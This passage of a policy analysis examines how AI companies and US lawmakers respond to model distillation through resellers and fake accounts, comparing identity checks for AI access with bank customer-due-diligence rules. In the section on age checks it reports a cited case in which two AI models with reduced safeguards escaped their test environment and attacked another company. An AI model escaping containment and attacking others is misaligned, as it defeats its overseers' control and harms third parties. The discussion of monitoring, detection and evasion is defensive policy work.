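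The companies measured these results themselves, and attackers will probably adapt. The defences also affect honest customers, some of whom have had to change their software. Those who do not may pay more or get worse answers. Anthropic reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but OpenAI did not publish a comparable figure.

OpenAI still removes thousands to tens of thousands of suspicious accounts a week. At that rate, removing 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's February report, would take no more than a few weeks.

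### Duties for resellers

Routing services and resellers are an obvious place to add identity checks, because many know who their customers are. The rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required foreign resellers of cloud infrastructure to check their customers' identities, but it apparently did not cover access to finished models.

Since 20 November, OpenAI has required any business that lets other people connect directly to its models to get its approval. Businesses that only use a model inside their own product are exempt. The rule gives OpenAI some control over legitimate routing services, which would lose customers if they lost access to its models. Unauthorised resellers already break OpenAI's rules and can ignore this one too.

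A further modest step would be to require routing services to attach a permanent code to each customer's requests. A model provider could then recognise a customer's activity without learning the customer's name. The codes would work better if they were compatible across all routing services, but AI companies could then also follow customers from one service to another.

CNAS wants Commerce to put foreign resellers on the Entity List if they have helped with distillation, along with foreign routing services that distillers have used and that lacked adequate KYC checks. Listing a reseller would make it harder for it to buy American goods and would warn companies to avoid it. But Commerce has not generally treated access to a model as an export, so a listing might not forbid an AI company from answering the reseller's requests. CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act partly for this reason.

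A reseller can also close and reopen under another name, much as criminals use anonymous shell companies. CNAS therefore recommends that AI companies look more closely at new intermediaries that share staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a listed one. It also wants FinCEN to warn banks about payments to transfer stations, which could lead investigators to the people who run them.

Prosecution is possible but slow. Selling stolen or fraudulent login details may already break US fraud and computer misuse laws. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so even one service involved four legal systems.

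### Sharing signals between companies

If a distiller spreads its requests across several AI companies, those companies can detect it more easily by comparing what they have seen. Anthropic and OpenAI both share some warning signs with other developers, but legal uncertainty slows this sharing.

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The government gave an assurance in 2014 about sharing information on cyber threats, and a 2015 law protects companies that share it. It is unclear whether either applies to distillation, because distillers usually abuse ordinary accounts instead of breaking into a network. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals of distillation, but not prices or other commercial secrets.

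The Stored Communications Act is a separate obstacle because it restricts what providers can disclose about customers' communications and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether a company can use that exception to share signals routinely with the whole industry. Official guidance could clarify how far the exception goes, but only Congress could extend it.

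CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of suspicious requests instead of the requests themselves. If several companies found matching or similar hashes, they could investigate without showing one another what their customers had written. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist videos and images. Detecting distillation this way may be harder, because the prompts vary and honest customers may write similar ones.

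The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps its members share information and could run such a system. When CNAS wrote its report, xAI was not a member. CNAS also wants American routing services to join for this purpose. That would help because they hold the information that connects a request to a customer.

Sharing could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a university laboratory that sends thousands of similar prompts for an experiment, the laboratory could lose access to every leading model. Companies should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and give the customer a way to challenge it. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users, but a company may not know which users are legitimate until it has investigated them.

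### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

In a memorandum on distillation issued on 23 April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). The government promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold the attackers accountable. The joint advisory in September included some of that intelligence.

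The memorandum does not require AI companies or resellers to check anyone. IAPS also criticises it for not addressing the advanced chips that distillers need to use the data, including chips they rent abroad, and for specifying no penalties.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the US House on 15 April, would add penalties for foreign companies that extract abilities from closed American models without permission. The government would identify these companies and publish a list of them. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets.

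The bill would let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, its use of coordinated accounts, its focus on particular abilities, and any match between its activity and another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same signals, and none of them depends on knowing the customer's real name.

The bill also covers foreign businesses that "knowingly and intentionally" supply accounts to people whom a model's owner has excluded because of their location. These businesses could face export restrictions and sanctions, although the public list would include only the distillers. The bill would not cover American routing services, or foreign ones that supplied such accounts through carelessness.

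The bill is very broad in other ways. It counts a breach of a company's terms of service as an attack if the terms prohibit using the model's answers to train another model. It also treats any foreign organisation that carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. A French start-up could therefore risk sanctions for breaking a contract with OpenAI. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* proposes limiting the definition to systematic extraction through fraudulent accounts, explicitly protecting research, and publishing a summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

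Under the bill, companies could voluntarily share information with Commerce. IAPS points out that the bill does not resolve the antitrust and privacy questions about companies sharing information with each other.

In August four senators introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or BLADE Act. In *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), its sponsors promise to expose the foreign organisations responsible, work with industry on detection, and authorise export controls and financial sanctions. In October two House members proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, under which a government standards agency would write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance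 for distillation attacks*).

| | Measures against distillers | Measures against those who supply access | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Intelligence for their targets; possible penalties later | None specified | Issued in April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list, possible export restrictions and sanctions | Possible export restrictions and sanctions for foreign suppliers who act knowingly | Approved by a House committee 43–0 in April; apparently not law |
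| BLADE Act | Public exposure, export controls and sanctions | Not mentioned separately in the sponsors' summary | Sent to the Senate Banking Committee in August; apparently no further action |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary guidance for their targets | None | Proposed in October |

In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the House bill. These bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

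The two sanctions bills would punish distillers after the government had identified them, but would not make their accounts easier to find. A ban on serving DeepSeek would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses to serve DeepSeek but had not recognised it behind the false accounts. Penalties might still deter a company that needs American chips or does business in dollars. But Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the Entity List when it released the hacking-capable model that worried the House committees.

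## Where the comparison with banks holds and where it fails

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) follows the bank rules closely in places, including the 25 percent ownership threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their checks without a binding rule to follow, and those checks are much less like a bank's.

| | US banks | Commerce's 2024 proposal | OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 |
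|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every new customer | Foreign customers, and American companies with a foreign beneficial owner | Applicants for restricted access and some suspicious accounts |
| Data collected | Name, address, tax number; date of birth for individuals | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, log of internet addresses | Photo ID and often a selfie; name, address and registration details for organisations |
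| Ownership threshold | 25 percent, plus one person who runs the company | 25 percent, or "substantial control" | Neither company lists owners among the details it requires |
| Verification | Reasonable belief, within a reasonable time of opening | Reasonable belief, before opening | Each company sets its own standard |
| Monitoring | Transactions, until the account closes | No general duty, but providers describe their detection tools | Automatic checks on requests and answers |
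| Reports | Suspicions and large cash transactions, to FinCEN | Large foreign training runs, to Commerce | No general duty; Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity to the government |
| Retention | Generally five years | Two years after the account closes | No published period for identity documents |
| Inspection | Bank examiners | Commerce reviews written programs and can request audits | No routine government inspection |
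| Penalties | Fines; prison for wilful violations | $250,000 or twice the transaction; prison for wilful violations | None specific to weak checks |
| Protection for those who report | Immunity from lawsuits | None in the text | No equivalent to the banks' immunity |

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises FATF's Recommendation 10 as requiring banks to verify the customer's identity, identify the beneficial owners, and understand the purpose of the relationship. Commerce's proposal left out purpose, and the AI companies' published requirements leave out owners. Each piece of information helps a bank to judge the others. For example, a bakery owned by an arms dealer deserves a closer look, but a bank that knew only the type of business or only the owner would have no reason to take one.

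### Whom to check

A bank checks every customer, so a criminal gains little by claiming to be American. Under Commerce's proposal, a customer who made that claim could have avoided the rule entirely. A foreign hacker might have supported the claim by using a Delaware company and an American willing to pose as its owner.

Egan and Heim instead suggested a light check on ordinary cloud accounts and full due diligence above their threshold of computing power. This is closer to bank practice, because banks identify every customer and look harder at those they consider risky.

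Model companies mostly decide whom to check by what the customer wants to do. Anthropic also excludes some customers by ownership, and its usage policy of 12 November clarifies that this covers control as well as a majority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The ownership form that banks use would not be enough to enforce this, because it can miss several small owners who together hold a majority, just as it can miss sanctioned owners with small stakes. Anthropic would need to ask customers for the total stake held by people in each unsupported region.

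### Where a report would go

The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, with funding for 350 staff. FinCEN can also exchange intelligence with similar agencies abroad through the Egmont Group, which had 166 members when Egan and Heim wrote. They found no established body that policed access to computing power, and there is still no settled equivalent of FinCEN for AI companies.

Under its proposal, Commerce would have received the reports on large training runs directly. For hacking, each provider would have described its own process for telling "relevant authorities". A provider could have chosen the FBI, Commerce or another authority, so no agency would necessarily have seen all the hacking reports.

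President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not fill this gap, because its voluntary reviews of up to 30 days concern models rather than customers. Officials were also approving individual customers for GPT-5.6 at the time (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026), but OpenAI said it did not want such approval to become "the long-term default".

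A central agency would be useful because a customer banned by one AI company can go to another. If both companies reported the customer, the agency could connect the two accounts.

Banks tend to report too much, but AI companies could easily end up reporting too little, partly because they would have lacked the banks' immunity from lawsuits. Commerce's heavy penalties would have pushed cloud companies to report training runs, but without that immunity, a company with only a vague suspicion of hacking might have decided it was safer not to report it.

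Egan and Heim also warn that a new regulator would know much less about the technology than the companies it supervised. It might have trouble noticing a badly run scheme, and could come to depend on the industry's account of what was reasonable. They recommend bringing in outside researchers and officials from places with experience of regulating AI.

### What counts as suspicious

Money laundering is a crime with a legal definition, and bank staff can learn its common patterns. One of these patterns, splitting cash deposits to avoid a report, is itself a crime.

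Hacking is fairly easy to define. The Commerce Department described it as unlawful activity that seeks to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. AI training was harder, because a cloud company would have had to judge what a future model might let somebody else do. Commerce's list of worrying capabilities included generating disinformation, much of which is legal in the United States.

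The proposal also had no clear counterpart to the crime of splitting deposits. Its definition of a transaction included arrangements designed to evade special measures, but did not mention those designed to keep a training run from being reported.

Model companies write their own definitions of misuse. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data, even for verified security professionals. These prohibitions are reasonable, but they describe what someone does with the model's help, and the same code can be used in an authorised test or a real attack.

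A bank can reduce this uncertainty by comparing a customer's activity with their past behaviour. An AI company could try the same, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A $40,000 payment from an unknown foreign company is unusual for a bakery, but an employee of the bakery who asks a chatbot about flour prices, a rash and computer viruses on the same afternoon may just be curious.

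### What each business can see

A bank sees the transaction it has to judge, though it may not know the reason for the payment. Egan and Heim note that confidentiality clauses restrict cloud companies to general measurements such as chip-hours. A cloud company is therefore a little like a bank that knows the total value of a customer's payments but not where they went.

A model provider is better placed than either of them because it can read a request and refuse it before harm is done. OpenAI monitors API use for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and may limit access while it reviews them. It expects this to affect only a small share of traffic but warns that the monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate research.

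Resellers and downloadable models limit this advantage, and reading requests is more intrusive than reading a bank statement.

### Ten million accounts and 50 training runs

Dangerous customers are probably rare, which makes them hard to find even with a very good check. As a hypothetical example, take a model provider with 10 million API accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its check catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

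- Malicious accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Innocent accounts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999
- Total: 100,098

Only about one flagged account in 1,000 is malicious. If staff spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take more than 33,000 hours, about a year's work for 17 people. If the provider cut off every flagged account instead, it would lose almost 100,000 innocent customers to stop 99 malicious ones.

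The check could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000 if half the flagged accounts were to be malicious. Running a second, equally accurate check on the flagged accounts would narrow them to about 98 malicious accounts and 1,000 innocent ones if the two checks made their mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, because a security tester whose work sets off one filter is likely to set off the next.

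Nobody outside the companies knows how many accounts are malicious, and the number depends on the kind of misuse being counted. If 10,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to ordinary fraudsters, the same check would flag 109,800 accounts, of which 9,900, or about one in 11, would be fraudulent. A larger share of flags is correct when there are more offenders to find, so a check can work tolerably against common fraud and still be nearly useless for finding the few people who want to build a biological weapon.

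If a cloud industry had 50 customers running very large training jobs, one reviewer could spend a full working week on each and finish in about a year. Nobody would need an automatic check, and the reviewer could visit a customer's office or telephone its investors, which no filter can do.

Supervision is also easier because few companies can rent out computing power on this scale. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle among those with the most advanced computing power, and thought a government team could spot-check customers itself. The industry could become harder to supervise if customers went abroad. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough electrical capacity for a large training run, though only a minority contained AI chips.

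Hand review can show who the 50 customers are and whether their explanations make sense, but it cannot reliably show whether their models will be dangerous. It also does nothing about the 10 million people who might use those models later.

### When one miss is too many

In the example, the check misses one malicious account in 100. Bank regulators would welcome that result, because they now stop so little criminal money. A missed transfer is rarely a disaster, and the money usually has to move again before the criminal can spend it, so another bank has a chance to notice.

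An answer from an AI model does not have to pass through another company's checks. Suppose a provider's identity checks stop 99 of 100 malicious customers. That is a good result if the customer they miss wanted help with a fraudulent email. But if that customer wanted help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, stopping the other 99 does little to make up for it, and a record of the customer's name will come too late to prevent the harm. Nobody knows how likely this is, and most misuse may resemble the ordinary crime that banks already deal with. Still, the possibility is a strong argument against relying on identity checks for the most dangerous requests.

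AI providers could instead refuse some requests from everybody. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends this for one category of content, with an exception for researchers testing the safeguards. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise their work could access a second category, and everyone could access the rest. The provider would then need to tell good customers from bad ones only for the second category, where a mistake should matter less than in the first.

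*BioTIER* lists shared login details, false identities and uneven supervision between institutions among the problems with verifying users. Someone confirmed to be a scientist at a university may still want to do harm, and *BioTIER* notes that intent is hard to verify as well as identity.

### DNA orders and age checks

Makers of synthetic DNA face a similar but in some ways easier problem. Unlike a cloud company, they know exactly what they are supplying. They can ask who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses. Their checks could also catch someone an AI company missed, because a person with a design for a virus may still need to buy the DNA.

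*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding system for verifying customers who order synthetic DNA or seek access to AI models, and describes cloud companies' customer checks as inconsistent. Legislators therefore cannot copy a finished set of rules from the DNA industry. Banking, by contrast, has binding duties and decades of evidence about how businesses respond to them.

The same review proposes several layers of protection. Model developers would test their models before release, cloud companies would monitor misuse, and research funders would make funding conditional on a biosecurity review. This suits AI better than a single check at the start because each layer may catch what the others miss.

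Age checks on websites illustrate a risk of checking everyone. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) argues that these checks create stores of passports, driving licences and selfies that attract hackers, and that AI models capable of hacking make those stores more dangerous to keep. In the paper's main example, two OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

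The European Union has tried to reduce this risk with an app that proves a user is old enough without telling the website who they are. Kolas objects that users must still prove their identity to set up the app, so hackers can target that step. An AI company could use a similar proof to confirm that someone was a licensed security tester, for example. But an investigator eventually needs a name, which an age check does not, so somebody would have to keep a record linking the proof to the person.

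### Could AI companies do better than banks?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks by compute providers a "natural extension" of the success of such checks in finance. It cites FinCEN's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank as evidence that governments can enforce the rules seriously. The fine was serious, but it is a poor example of the checks succeeding, because it punished the bank for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

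One reason for optimism is that model companies can limit what a customer does, rather than only accept or refuse the customer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes a similar case for verified access to cybersecurity models. Keeping a model entirely closed would reduce misuse, but only a few defenders, chosen privately by the developer, would benefit. Opening it to everyone would help both defenders and attackers. Verified access with continued monitoring falls between these two options.

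Model companies also have a stronger interest than banks do in catching some of their worst customers. A launderer brings a bank deposits and fees, while a company that distils a model is helping to build a competitor. This interest does not extend to every kind of misuse, since an ordinary criminal with a paid subscription is as profitable as any other subscriber.

The main reason for pessimism is that the identity checks already share some of the weaknesses of the banks' checks. When OpenAI introduced checks on organisations in 2025, one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), so the same person could have vouched for four organisations in a year. OpenAI has since limited each person to one account or organisation.

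The common reasons OpenAI lists for failing its identity check are mostly problems with documents, such as a blurry or expired ID or details that do not match. The list probably leaves out some signs of fraud. Still, an honest applicant with a damaged passport may fail a check that a criminal with an undamaged one passes.

Anthropic looks more closely at organisations that want to carry out authorised attacks, but high demand has already delayed those reviews. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, make applicants wait or accept weaker evidence. Banks under similar pressure often settled for routine checks.

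Model companies therefore have their clearest advantage over banks in monitoring requests and limiting what the model will do, neither of which requires identity documents. If they put most of their effort into collecting documents, they would copy the part of the bank system that criminals find easiest to get around. Compute providers, by contrast, see too little of their customers' work to rely on monitoring, but they have so few very large customers that they could investigate each one properly.
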